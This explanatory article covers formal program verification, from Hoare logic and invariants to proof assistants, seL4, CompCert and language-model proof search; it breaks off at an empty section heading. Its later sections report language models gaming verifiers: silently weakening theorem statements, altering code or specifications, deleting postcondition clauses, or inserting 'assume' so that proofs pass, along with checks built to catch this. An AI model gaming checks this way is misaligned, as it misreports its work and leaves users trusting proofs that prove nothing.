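# Proving programs correct with proof assistants and deep learning

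## Specifications, proofs and proof assistants

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program behaves as its authors require. The proof starts from a specification, a precise written statement of what the program must do, and covers every input the specification allows. Such proofs can run to many thousands of small steps, so researchers write them in proof assistants, programs that check each step against fixed rules of logic. For decades specialists wrote almost all of these proofs by hand, which took so much work that they used the method only for a few critical systems. Deep learning, a branch of machine learning, has produced neural networks trained on text and code that can now do much of this writing.

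### What testing leaves open

Programmers mostly gain confidence in their code by running it. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), a paper that founded much of the field, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare described how a programmer tries a program on particular cases, changes it when a result is wrong, and after a reasonably wide variety of successes believes that it will always work. He added that testing often took more than half the time of a project.

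Consider a function of one line that finds the midpoint between two positions in a list, as a program does when it searches a sorted list by repeated halving:

`m := (lo + hi) / 2`

The division rounds down, and the computer stores each number in 32 bits, so `lo` and `hi` lie between 0 and 4,294,967,295. The function works on any list of ordinary length. But if both positions equal 3,000,000,000, their sum does not fit into 32 bits and wraps round to 1,705,032,704. The function then returns 852,516,352 instead of 3,000,000,000. Tests on short lists will never reveal this error. Testing every input is also impractical, because there are about nine quintillion pairs with `lo` no greater than `hi`, and a machine that tried a billion of them a second would need nearly three centuries.

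Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In the same essay, he granted an exception for functions with only finitely many inputs, since one can try them all. The commentary *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* discusses this exception. At a billion tests a second, trying every input to a function of a single 32-bit number takes about four seconds, but exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow.

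A proof covers all the pairs at once. If `lo` ≤ `hi`, then 2·`lo` ≤ `lo` + `hi` ≤ 2·`hi`, and halving and rounding down gives `lo` ≤ `m` ≤ `hi`. This argument assumes ordinary arithmetic, in which sums never wrap. Anyone who tries to make it rigorous for 32-bit numbers cannot justify that assumption, and has to change the program or restrict its inputs. Hoare noticed early that if a program depends on a peculiarity of one machine, an attempt to prove it correct from machine-independent axioms will fail, so the programmer learns of the dependence before moving the program to another machine.

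### Preconditions, postconditions and what they leave out

A precondition states what must be true of the input and of the program's state before the program runs. For the midpoint function it has two clauses: `lo` ≤ `hi`, and `lo` + `hi` ≤ 4,294,967,295. A postcondition states what must be true of the result and the state when the program ends, here `lo` ≤ `m` ≤ `hi`. The two together form the function's specification. Putting the program between them gives a Hoare triple:

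{`lo` ≤ `hi` and `lo` + `hi` ≤ 4,294,967,295} `m := (lo + hi) / 2` {`lo` ≤ `m` ≤ `hi`}

The triple {P} C {Q} is the claim that if P holds before program C runs, and C ends, then Q holds afterwards. Hoare put the braces around the program. Apt and Olderog (2019) explain in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* that later writers moved them to the conditions so that they could insert further assertions into the program text.

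A triple guarantees nothing about inputs that violate its precondition, such as a call to the midpoint function with two positions of three billion. Its guarantee is also only as strong as its postcondition. The program `m := lo` satisfies the same triple but would make a binary search useless. To exclude this program, the specification's author has to add to the postcondition that `m` − `lo` and `hi` − `m` differ by at most one. The logic cannot detect that this clause is missing, because the triple is true without it.

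Because of the words "and C ends", a triple states only partial correctness, which means that the program's result is right whenever it ends. A totally correct program also always ends. Hoare's own worked example shows the difference. It divides `x` by `y` through repeated subtraction. The remainder `r` starts at `x` and the quotient `q` at zero, and as long as `y` ≤ `r`, the program subtracts `y` from `r` and adds one to `q`. Hoare proved, for all non-negative whole numbers and with no further precondition, that at the end `r` < `y` and `x` = `r` + `y`·`q`. If `y` is zero, the loop subtracts zero for ever. The triple is still true, since there is no final state that could violate the postcondition, but the program is totally correct only with the precondition `y` > 0. For the same reason, a loop that does nothing for ever is partially correct with respect to any specification.

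Hoare wrote that his notation carries the proviso that the program successfully terminates, and he counted a program that stops at some limit of the machine as failing to terminate. So on a machine that stops when a sum grows too large, the midpoint function is partially correct even without the second clause of its precondition, but total correctness still requires that clause.

To prove that a program ends, one usually finds a quantity that decreases with every step and cannot decrease forever. In the division program, `r` is such a quantity, because each pass subtracts `y` from it and it never drops below zero. Robert Floyd had already described this method for flowcharts when Hoare wrote, and *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1975) extended Hoare's rules so that a single proof could establish both correctness and termination. Not every verified program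 has been proved to terminate, so anyone told that a program is verified needs to know whether the proof covers termination.

### Proof assistants and automatic verifiers

Hoare's formal proof for the division program takes twelve lines, not counting two lemmas from arithmetic, and he called it excessively tedious. Real programs have thousands of lines. People who wrote such proofs on paper would make mistakes in them about as often as in the programs.

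A proof assistant is software in which a user writes definitions, states theorems about them and builds proofs that the software checks. The most relevant ones here are Isabelle, Lean and Rocq, formerly called Coq. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes working in Coq. Some automatic procedures handle routine arithmetic and equations, but the user mostly types a sequence of "tactics", elementary steps that guide the software through what remains to be proved. The software builds a complete proof from these tactics, and its kernel, a small separate component, checks that proof again. The software can later replay the saved script of tactics without the user.

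*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces proof assistants from Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn began in 1967, through Robin Milner's LCF in the 1970s to Coq in 1984 and Isabelle in 1986. A separate line of research, which started with a 1960 algorithm for the simplest kind of logical formula, aimed at programs that settle formulas without human guidance. Modern programs of this kind include SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, which can decide many formulas about things such as numbers and arrays.

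Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus check programs with an SMT solver. The user writes preconditions, postconditions and some hints beside the code. The verifier turns these into purely logical formulas, called verification conditions, and passes them to the solver. If the solver succeeds, the user never sees a proof. If it runs out of time or stops without an answer, the user has to guess what hint would have helped. Better engineering cannot remove this limit entirely, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. In a proof assistant, a person who sees why a statement holds can supply the missing steps one at a time. This is slower, but it can prove theorems on which the automatic tools fail, and both of the large systems described below depended on it.

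So someone has to write tactics or hints, and language models have turned out to be good at both. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. When asked for a proof, it produces a plausible one that may well be wrong. An agent is a language model that works in a loop and can call tools. It writes a proof, runs the proof assistant on it, reads the error message and tries again. The proof assistant checks the result, which a person has to do for most other things people ask language models to write.

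### From flowcharts to an operating-system kernel

People have wanted to prove programs correct for about as long as they have written them. Apt and Olderog start their history with a talk that Turing gave in Cambridge in 1949, at the launch of the EDSAC computer. He proposed that the programmer write down definite assertions that a checker could confirm one by one, and he showed the method on a routine that computes factorials by repeated addition. He also asked the programmer for a quantity that decreases until the machine stops.

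Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, turned this into a formal method, crediting Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn with earlier ideas. He attached a proposition to each connection in a flowchart. One then proves for each command that if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out will be true. It follows, by induction on the number of commands executed, that if the proposition at the program's entrance is true at the start, the proposition at its exit will be true if the program finishes. Floyd also saw that a machine could do much of the work. The programmer would write propositions only for the entrances and for one point in each innermost loop (now called loop invariants), and a verifying program would fill in the rest and try to prove it. Users of Dafny work in a similar way today.

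Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to program text. He gave one rule for each kind of statement, so that a proof can follow the structure of the program. Forty years later, in *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) compared his aim to Euclid's. He wanted a few axioms strong enough to let programmers meet their responsibility to write correct code, but weak enough to leave the builders of different machines free. He wrote in 1969 that proving nontrivial programs "will not become widespread until considerably more powerful proof techniques become available", and that even then it would not be easy. He expected the rising cost of errors to make proofs worth the effort eventually.

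Early attempts to verify real systems confirmed the first half of that forecast. In the late 1970s, a team at UCLA tried to verify a secure version of the Unix operating system. After five person-years (a person-year is one person's work for a year), they had finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs, and the simplifications they needed had made their system ten times slower. Two projects finally finished verifying real systems in the 2000s.

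CompCert is a compiler that translates programs written in a large subset of the C language into instructions a processor can run. The version Leroy described in 2009 produced code for PowerPC processors, which are common in aircraft. He proved that whenever CompCert successfully translates a program that cannot "go wrong", for instance by reading outside an array, the translation behaves as the source code prescribes, with the same sequence of inputs and outputs. He noted that a compiler that rejected every program would also meet this specification, so only testing can show that CompCert is useful. In his tests on a small set of benchmarks, its code ran on average only 12% slower than code from the widely used GCC compiler at its second optimisation level.

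The development took 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms make up 14% of the lines, definitions of what the languages mean make up 10%, and proofs make up 76%, which is more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. Both totals grew with the compiler. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives 50,000 lines and four person-years, and course slides from the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* give about 100,000 lines and six person-years for 2018.

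seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. (It shares only the name with the kernel of a proof assistant.) Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, wrote an abstract specification of what each call to the kernel does, a more detailed version that a computer could run, and the final program of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They then proved in Isabelle that the detailed version does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed version allows. Every call to the kernel also terminates. They took the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware on trust, and Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the group behind the kernel, accordingly counts 7,500 lines of C as verified.

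Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Nine of those person-years went into reusable tools and libraries, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a second kernel of the same kind correct would take six person-years.

Before the verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects. The verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, which one would expect ordinary use to expose, and many of them could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

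A proof also has to be updated when its program changes, and the effort depends more on how much of the program the change affects than on the size of the change. Adding a call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. Another feature changed under 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and re-verifying it took about a person-year. By 2015, according to Trustworthy Systems, the proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines. The group's *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* reports extending the proof to the binary code that the processor runs.

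### Kleppmann's prediction

Few engineers followed these examples, and the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann thinks they had good reason. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, partly because developers would pay for the proofs while users bear the cost of the bugs. He calculated from the seL4 figures that each line of C had needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. He also estimated that perhaps a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs, which he called a wild guess.

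In his post of 8 December 2025, Kleppmann predicts that AI will make proving programs correct much easier and also more necessary. Language models were already writing proof scripts under expert guidance, and he expected the process to become fully automatic within a few years. Models also write more and more code that has to be checked, and he would rather have the model prove its code correct than have people review it. He thinks proof is a good task for a model that sometimes makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The specification remains hard, since a person must still decide whether the properties proved are the ones that matter. He considers this progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof. He suspects that engineers' habits will soon hold verification back more than the technology does.

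Figures from the seL4 project support his claim about relative effort. Its abstract specification took about four person-months and the proof specific to the kernel took 11 person-years, a ratio of about one to thirty. His estimate of half a person-day per line is on the high side, though, because it includes the tools and libraries. At the six person-years that Klein and colleagues expected for a repeat, the figure falls to a little over an hour per line, which is still far more than most software projects would spend.

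Recent events support Kleppmann's view on automation. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that in February 2026 an agent wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in roughly four days. The researcher who describes this had needed several months to write a comparable proof by hand. The researcher also warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem's statement to make it easier to prove. A proof checker can't catch this, because the proof is valid for the weaker statement. Kleppmann's argument that invented nonsense does no harm therefore holds only if someone makes sure the specification isn't weakened.

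His economics also leaves out the time people will have to spend reading the changes an agent makes during a proof. While proving the first layer of seL4, Klein and colleagues made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed one, and about half of these had to do with bugs in the algorithms or the design. They found those problems because they were struggling with the proof and could talk to the kernel's designers about it. An agent working on such a proof will run into the same problems, and it may fix them in ways the designers would not have chosen.

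## How a program and its conditions become a checked proof

The division program from Hoare's 1969 paper is short enough to follow from its text to a theorem that a machine accepts. Here it stands between a precondition and a postcondition:

```
{ x ≥ 0 and y > 0 }
q := 0; r := x;
while r ≥ y do
    r := r − y; q := q + 1
{ x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y }
```

The variables hold whole numbers of any size, so no sum can wrap round, and the program never changes `x` or `y`. Dividing 17 by 5 takes three passes through the loop:

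| | q | r | q·5 + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| After pass 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| After pass 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| After pass 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 |

At that point `r` is less than 5, so the loop stops with quotient 3 and remainder 2. Both variables change on every pass, but `q·5 + r` stays at 17, and the proof depends on this fact.

### Hoare's rules

A proof about a program needs rules that connect each kind of statement with the conditions before and after it. In the table below, P, Q, R and I stand for conditions, B stands for a test, and Q[E/v] stands for the condition Q with every v replaced by the expression E.

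| Statement | What one has to prove | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | nothing | {Q[E/v]} v := E {Q} |
| Sequence | {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} | {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} |
| Conditional | {P and B} C₁ {Q} and {P and not B} C₂ {Q} | {P} if B then C₁ else C₂ {Q} |
| Loop | {I and B} C {I} | {I} while B do C {I and not B} |

Another rule, the rule of consequence, links these triples to ordinary logic. After proving {P} C {Q}, one may replace P with any condition that implies P, and Q with any condition that Q implies. Hoare's paper contains all these rules except the one for conditionals.

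The assignment rule works backwards, from the postcondition to the precondition. For `q` to equal 3 after `q := q + 1`, the expression `q + 1` must equal 3 beforehand, so `q` must be 2. Gordon's Cambridge lecture notes, *Background reading on Hoare Logic* (2016), give two forward rules that look natural but are wrong. One would let a student prove that `x` is still 0 after `x := 1`, and the other would lead to 1 = 0 after the same assignment. A correct forward rule exists, but it needs an extra variable for the old value of `x`.

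The conditional rule splits a proof into two cases. Suppose a program sets `m` to the larger of `a` and `b` with `if a ≥ b then m := a else m := b`, and the postcondition is that `m` is at least as large as both. The first branch requires a ≥ a, which is always true, and a ≥ b, which is true because the test succeeded. The other branch is similar.

In the loop rule, I is the loop invariant. If one pass preserves I whenever the test is true, then any number of passes preserves it, and the test is false when the loop ends.

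Bad rules are surprisingly easy to write. Gordon derives a plausible rule for loops that count from one number to another, and uses it to prove that a loop from 3 to 1, which never runs, changes a variable from 3 to 2. Even after he repairs the rule, he can use it to prove 2 = 1 if the body of the loop changes the counter. The remedy is to define mathematically what each statement does to the program's variables, and to prove each rule from that definition. The proof is reliable only if the definition is accurate. Gordon cites work by G. Ligler showing that even the assignment rule failed in six ways for the real language Algol 60.

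### Dijkstra's weakest precondition

Hoare's rules leave open which conditions to write between the statements. In the 1970s Dijkstra turned most of this choice into a calculation, and Apt and Olderog think that Hoare's backward assignment rule probably gave him the idea. The weakest precondition wp(C, Q) is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees that C ends and that Q holds afterwards. Every other precondition that guarantees this implies it. To prove a program C totally correct, one therefore computes wp(C, Q) and shows that P implies it. For programs without loops the computation is mere substitution:

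- wp(v := E, Q) = Q[E/v]
- wp(C₁; C₂, Q) = wp(C₁, wp(C₂, Q))
- wp(if B then C₁ else C₂, Q) = (B implies wp(C₁, Q)) and (not B implies wp(C₂, Q))

Loops are harder to handle this way. Leaving termination aside, the condition that must hold before a loop starts has infinitely many parts. If the loop's test fails at once, Q must already hold; if it fails after one pass, Q must hold after that pass; and so on. Gordon writes this condition as an infinite formula. A technique of Kurt Gödel's turns it into a finite formula of arithmetic, but that formula encodes whole runs of the loop as numbers and is of little practical use in proofs. Verifiers instead require the user to supply an invariant.

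### The invariant and its three conditions

The run for 17 and 5 suggests the invariant for the division program:

x = q·y + r, and r ≥ 0, and y > 0

Three verification conditions now suffice for partial correctness. To get the first, take the invariant and work backwards through the two assignments before the loop, replacing `r` by `x` and then `q` by 0. The precondition must imply the result:

**Start.** If x ≥ 0 and y > 0, then x = 0·y + x, and x ≥ 0, and y > 0.

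The equation is true because 0·y is 0, and the precondition supplies the rest.

For the second condition, work backwards through the body of the loop, replacing `q` by `q + 1` and then `r` by `r − y`:

**Step.** If the invariant holds and r ≥ y, then x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y), r − y ≥ 0, and y > 0.

Multiplying out gives q·y + y + r − y, which simplifies to q·y + r, and this equals x by the invariant. The test r ≥ y gives r − y ≥ 0, and `y` has not changed.

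**Exit.** If the invariant holds and r < y, then x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y.

Every part of this conclusion is already among the assumptions.

Hoare's rules derive the theorem from these three conditions. The loop rule uses the step condition to give a triple for the loop. The sequence rule and the start condition join that triple to the two assignments. The rule of consequence then uses the exit condition to establish the postcondition. The conditions contain only arithmetic, with no assignments or loops.

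A badly chosen invariant makes the proof fail even when the program is correct. The statement q = 0 is true at the start but false after the first pass through the loop. The statement r ≤ x remains true after every pass but is too weak to imply the postcondition. A subtler mistake is to leave r ≥ 0 out of the correct invariant. The start and step conditions can still be proved, but nothing then shows at the exit that the remainder is not negative. An unproved condition may therefore mean that either the program or the invariant is wrong.

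### Why the loop ends

The three conditions do not prove that the loop terminates. The proof of termination uses the remainder `r`, called the variant. The invariant keeps `r` from becoming negative, and `r` gets smaller on every pass because y > 0. If `r` starts at 17, it can shrink at most 17 times, so the loop must end.

The proof needs y > 0 only to show that the variant `r` decreases. The start, step and exit conditions are provable without it, so the triple holds even for division by zero, where the loop never ends. With x = 17 and y = 0, `r` stays at 17 while `q` counts upwards, and the invariant 17 = q·0 + 17 holds on every pass. The proof fails at the variant because r − 0 is not less than `r`.

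In *Euclidean division*, Filliâtre writes the program for Why3, a verifier that generates conditions in this way. His version states the invariant on one line and the variant, `r`, on another. He also reconstructs Hoare's original and marks it `diverges` because Hoare did not prove termination. He then uses Why3 to confirm that the nine laws of arithmetic Hoare assumed are true of the ordinary integers. This is sensible because one can prove any program correct from contradictory assumptions.

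### Handing the conditions to a solver

A person or a program still has to prove the conditions. Dafny and Verus pass them to an SMT solver, usually Z3. A 2026 course at the University of Washington has students build a small verifier of this kind. It removes the loops, works backwards through the remaining code using the weakest-precondition rules, and then sends the resulting formulas to Z3.

The verifier replaces the division loop with loop-free code. The new code checks the invariant, gives `q` and `r` arbitrary new values, and assumes that the invariant holds for them. If r ≥ y, it runs the loop body once and checks the invariant again. Otherwise it checks the postcondition. Because the values are arbitrary, checking one pass covers every pass the loop could make.

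The solver then looks for a counterexample. For the step condition, this means numbers that satisfy the invariant and r ≥ y but violate the conclusion. If the solver proves that none exist, the condition is true. If it finds some, the verifier can show them to the user. For instance, if the invariant omits r ≥ 0, the exit condition fails for x = 4, y = 5, q = 1 and r = −1. The program never reaches such a state, so an experienced user would know to strengthen the invariant rather than repair the code.

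The solver may also fail to find an answer. The step condition multiplies two unknowns, `q` and `y`, and no algorithm can decide all formulas about whole numbers that contain such products. This one is easy because, after multiplying out, the solver can treat q·y as a single unknown. For harder formulas, the solver relies on heuristics, and a small change to the program can make it search differently. Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3, met this problem at Microsoft. According to the non-profit behind Lean, Z3 caught thousands of defects there, but minor edits to the code broke proofs about whole programs. He started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic and interactive proof.

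### Building a proof for a kernel

In Lean and Rocq, every theorem needs a proof term, an expression that records each step of its proof. For example, part of the exit condition is that r < y. When the loop ends, we know that y ≤ r is false, a fact named `h`. Lean's library contains a lemma, `Nat.lt_of_not_le`, which proves that for any numbers a and b, if a ≤ b is false, then b < a. The proof term applies this lemma to `h`. To check it, the kernel looks up the lemma, substitutes `y` for a and `r` for b, and compares the conclusion with r < y. If the term used the wrong lemma, the conclusion would not match and the kernel would reject the term.

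Tactics build these terms, but no one has to trust them, because the kernel rejects any bad term that a buggy tactic produces. Isabelle provides the same protection by allowing only its kernel to create objects of the type "theorem". Every theorem must therefore have come from the kernel's rules, so Isabelle does not need to keep a term.

A user of either method trusts several things in common: the specification, the formal meaning of the programming language, the compiler and the hardware. They differ in the middle:

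| Component | Dafny or Verus | Lean with kernel-checked tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Generator of the conditions | trusted | the kernel checks its work |
| SMT solver | trusted | not needed |
| Kernel | none | trusted |

The components in the first column are large. Z3 alone has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and an error in the solver or the generator could make a false condition pass. A kernel is much smaller, and because a proof term is a finished object, a second program can check it again. The second check is useful because kernels have had errors too. Lean's main kernel is in C++, and other people have written independent ones in Rust and in Lean itself.

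The trusted base can be large even when the kernel is small, because it also includes any tools that connect the proof to the running program. SampCert, a library that adds random noise to data to protect privacy, has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof. For the version used at Amazon, a custom tool, rather than Lean's compiler, extracts the running code from the Lean program, so users have to trust that tool. Similarly, Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean functions, and a proof about those functions applies to the Rust program only if the translation is correct.

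### Tools that combine the two

Lean's `mvcgen` tactic generates verification conditions inside the proof assistant, so users no longer have to choose between generating conditions automatically and having a kernel check the proof. The tutorial *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen*, from Lean's manual, demonstrates it on a loop that adds up the numbers in an array. The user supplies the invariant that the running total equals the sum of the elements seen so far. The tactic returns conditions for the loop's start, step and exit, as in the division example, and another tactic, `grind`, proves all three. `grind` uses methods from SMT solvers but produces ordinary proof terms. The final theorem states that the function returns the sum of the array. It doesn't mention invariants or preconditions, so a reader can understand it without knowing how it was proved.

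`mvcgen` can also suggest an invariant, but the tutorial warns that the suggestion will not be enough for the proof and serves mainly as a reminder of the notation. The user still has to supply the right invariant because the system cannot infer it.

Velvet is a complete verifier inside Lean, with a programming style close to Dafny's. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) applies it to a method that decides whether a number is not prime. Velvet generates 15 conditions, and SMT-based automation and Lean tactics prove 14 of them. The last is a fact about when a number is prime, and a person or an AI prover has to prove it step by step. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a language model writes Velvet programs and works in the same order, first sending all conditions to the solver cvc5 and then proving whatever is left with tactics.

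Velvet's developers have also proved in Lean that its conditions imply the program's correctness, so users don't have to trust the generator that produces those conditions. The theorem does not cover results from an outside solver. If cvc5 reports that a condition is true, the user has to trust cvc5 unless it also supplies a proof that Lean can replay.

For a long time, speed was a good reason to prefer Dafny. Generating conditions inside a proof assistant took disproportionately longer as programs grew, because the assistant had to build a proof for every step. Lean's developers report that Velvet used to run about three times slower than Dafny. After they moved Velvet to a new internal framework, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks and close on the other three. They call these results preliminary, and they are comparing their own system with a competitor's. If the figures hold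 up, users give up little or no speed for the smaller trusted base.

### Pointers and separation logic

The assignment rule assumes that changing one variable does not change the others. This is false for programs with pointers, which are variables that hold the address of a cell in memory. If `p` and `s` hold the same address, storing 3 in the cell at `p` also changes the value at `s`. In 1969, Hoare listed pointers among the features that present real difficulty.

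Arrays raise the same problem on a small scale, since `A[i]` and `A[j]` are the same element if i = j. Hoare solved this by treating an assignment to one element as an assignment of a whole new array. One could treat all of memory as a single array in this way, but then every proof has to state which addresses differ, and ten pointers make 45 pairs.

Separation logic builds these statements into its notation. John Reynolds and Peter O'Hearn developed its modern form from early ideas of Rod Burstall. The formula p ↦ 1 describes a piece of memory consisting of a single cell, at address `p`, that contains 1. The formula P ∗ Q means that memory splits into two parts that share no cells, with P true of one and Q true of the other. So p ↦ 1 ∗ s ↦ 2 can be true only if `p` and `s` differ, and after 3 is stored at `p`, p ↦ 3 ∗ s ↦ 2 holds.

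The frame rule extends this to whole programs. If {P} C {Q} holds, then so does {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}, provided C does not assign to any variable that appears in R. Someone who has proved a procedure correct for the memory it uses can then call it in a program with millions of other cells, and whatever R says about those cells will still be true after the call. The rule would be wrong with an ordinary "and" in place of ∗, because R might then describe a cell that C changes.

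A standard exercise is to reverse a linked list, in which each item holds a pointer to the next. The program reverses the pointers one at a time, so at any moment there are two lists, the part still to do and the part already reversed. The invariant is that the two lists occupy separate memory, and that reversing the first and appending the second gives the reverse of the original. For example, after one step on the list 1, 2, 3, the first list is 2, 3 and the second is 1. Reversing the first and appending the second gives 3, 2, 1. If the two lists shared an item, changing a pointer in one could damage the other.

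Some languages reduce the need for this logic. Rust's compiler enforces ownership rules that prevent other parts of a program from reading or changing a piece of data while one part has permission to modify it. Verus and Aeneas use this guarantee to reason about most Rust data as if it were ordinary values. Programmers can bypass the rules in code marked "unsafe", where proofs must again account for which parts of the program may access which memory.

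### Finding a proof and checking one

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary triple is true. Gordon shows this with the triple {true} C {false}, which is true exactly when C never ends, because no final state satisfies the postcondition "false". A program that could decide all triples could therefore decide whether any given program ends, which Turing proved impossible. Some individual cases are also unsolved. For example, one loop halves `x` when it is even, replaces it by 3x + 1 when it is odd, and stops at 1. The Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have not settled, is that this loop stops for every positive starting integer.

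Stephen Cook showed that, for simple languages, Hoare's rules are enough to prove every true triple, if one can express the necessary conditions and has some way of proving true statements of ordinary mathematics. A suitable invariant then always exists, because the condition that must hold before a loop for its result to be correct, if the loop ends, is itself an invariant. But proving anything with this invariant can be as hard as the original problem. A computer could try all possible proofs in order of length and would eventually find one if it existed, but this would take far too long, and if there were no proof the search would never end.

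A program can check a finished proof one line at a time, confirming that each line either matches the pattern of an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines. In Hoare's twelve-line proof, line 9 combines lines 7 and 8 by the sequence rule. Checking this step requires no insight into division, only a comparison to confirm that the postcondition of line 7 is the precondition of line 8.

This suits a language model, which may produce many bad proofs for each good one. If a model's attempts are independent and only 1% of them are correct, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one correct proof, and the kernel rejects the incorrect ones. The accepted proof is as good as an expert's. Using tests instead of the kernel is much less safe, because each further attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass. Repeated attempts also increase the risk from anything the kernel doesn't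 check, such as a weak specification or an error in the kernel itself. If the search fails, the theorem may be false or just hard to prove.

Finding a proof and checking it are harder to separate with an SMT solver. The user supplies a program with its invariants and hints, and the solver has to search for the proof again on every run, so it may succeed today and time out after an update. A kernel only follows steps that someone has already found. This matters for an agent because a rejected proof term definitely contains a mistake, but a solver can time out even when the program and its annotations are correct.

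### Side effects, timing and concurrency

Simple preconditions and postconditions describe the values of variables before and after a single run. Several important properties do not fit this form.

The rules assume that evaluating an expression changes nothing. Gordon imagines an expression that sets `y` to 1 and then returns 2. If `y` starts at 0 and a program assigns the expression's value to `x`, the assignment rule lets one prove that `y` is still 0 afterwards, which is false. Verifiers either forbid such expressions or split them into separate statements first. The program's state must be extended to record effects on the outside world, such as sending a message. A common solution is to add a list of all inputs and outputs, so that a postcondition can describe what the program sent and in which order.

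Running time does not appear in a triple either. One can add a counter that goes up by one on each pass and, for the division program, prove that it ends equal to `q`. The counter measures steps, but the time in seconds also depends on the processor. Cryptographic code often has to meet a stricter requirement, that its running time reveals nothing about a secret key. This property compares two runs with different keys, so no single run can violate it. Relational Hoare logic, which Apt and Olderog include in their survey of alternative approaches, is used to reason about pairs of runs.

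The rules also fail for concurrent programs, in which parts called threads run at the same time. Run alone from x = 0, the statement `x := x + 1` always leaves `x` equal to 1. If two threads each execute it once, the result may be 2, but it is 1 if both threads read 0 before either writes. A proof about one thread therefore has to show that no step of the other can make false the conditions it relies on. When the threads use separate memory, separation logic lets one prove each thread correct on its own and join the results with ∗. For memory that they share, one needs an invariant that every thread preserves.

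Many concurrent programs, such as web servers, are also supposed to run forever. Partial correctness is no use for them, because a server that runs forever satisfies it even if it ignores every request. Instead, people usually specify how these programs behave over time, for instance that every request eventually receives an answer, and prove it in a temporal logic.

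## How language models search for proofs

Most systems do not change a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, while it searches for a proof. The model's second attempt therefore differs from its first only by chance or because it has been given new text. Much of the work on proof search is about choosing that text, which usually includes the last failed attempt and the checker's error messages.

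### One round on the division program

Suppose a model receives the division program with its precondition and postcondition and must write the loop invariant. It proposes x = q·y + r and y > 0, but omits r ≥ 0. A script inserts the two proposed clauses into the file and runs a verifier such as Dafny.

The start and step conditions pass, but the exit condition fails. The verifier reports that it cannot prove `0 ≤ r` when the loop ends, and points to the line of the postcondition with this clause. Dafny can sometimes add a counterexample, such as a state in which `r` is −1.

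The script sends the model its previous attempt and this message. The message indicates that the equation is fine but a fact about the sign of `r` is missing, so the model adds `r ≥ 0` to the invariant. The verifier then checks everything again, because the new clause must also be true at the start and after every pass. This check succeeds, so the proof is complete after two attempts.

Other replies to the same message would not have worked. If the model had asserted r ≥ 0 after the loop, the verifier would have rejected the assertion for the same reason it rejected the postcondition. Copying the whole postcondition into the invariant, including r < y, would have caused a new error at the start of the loop, because 17 is not less than 5. The model could also have made the error disappear by deleting 0 ≤ r from the postcondition, or by writing `assume r ≥ 0`, which makes Dafny accept the statement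 without proof.

Language models sometimes write proofs that change the code or the specification, or that assume what they had to prove. *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes proofs for Rust programs in Verus. Of the 2,637 candidates that its models produced on 150 tasks, 326 had one of these faults. A script therefore has to inspect each candidate as well as run the verifier. The system in *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) checks that every original precondition and postcondition is still there and rejects commands such as `assume`. A second language model then looks for subtler cheating, such as a predicate redefined so that it is always true.

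### Showing the model the right lemmas

The division program and everything else the model needs fit on one page, but most theorems depend on definitions and lemmas from elsewhere, and a model without them has to guess. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, tested language models on two mature Rocq projects. The models did significantly better when given the earlier part of the same file, or the statements from other files that the original proof relies on. Bayazıt and colleagues used existing human-written proofs to find those statements from other files, which isn't possible for a new theorem.

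To prove a new theorem, the system has to search for useful lemmas. Lean's main library, mathlib, had over two million lines by 2025, far too many to show a model at once. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave models a tool that searches the library by an English description or by the form of the lemma's statement. A model that needs to get from "y ≤ r is false" to r < y can search for a lemma of that form instead of guessing the name `Nat.lt_of_not_le`. In its first ten turns on a task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran about five searches for every proof it submitted.

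### One tactic at a time, or the whole proof at once

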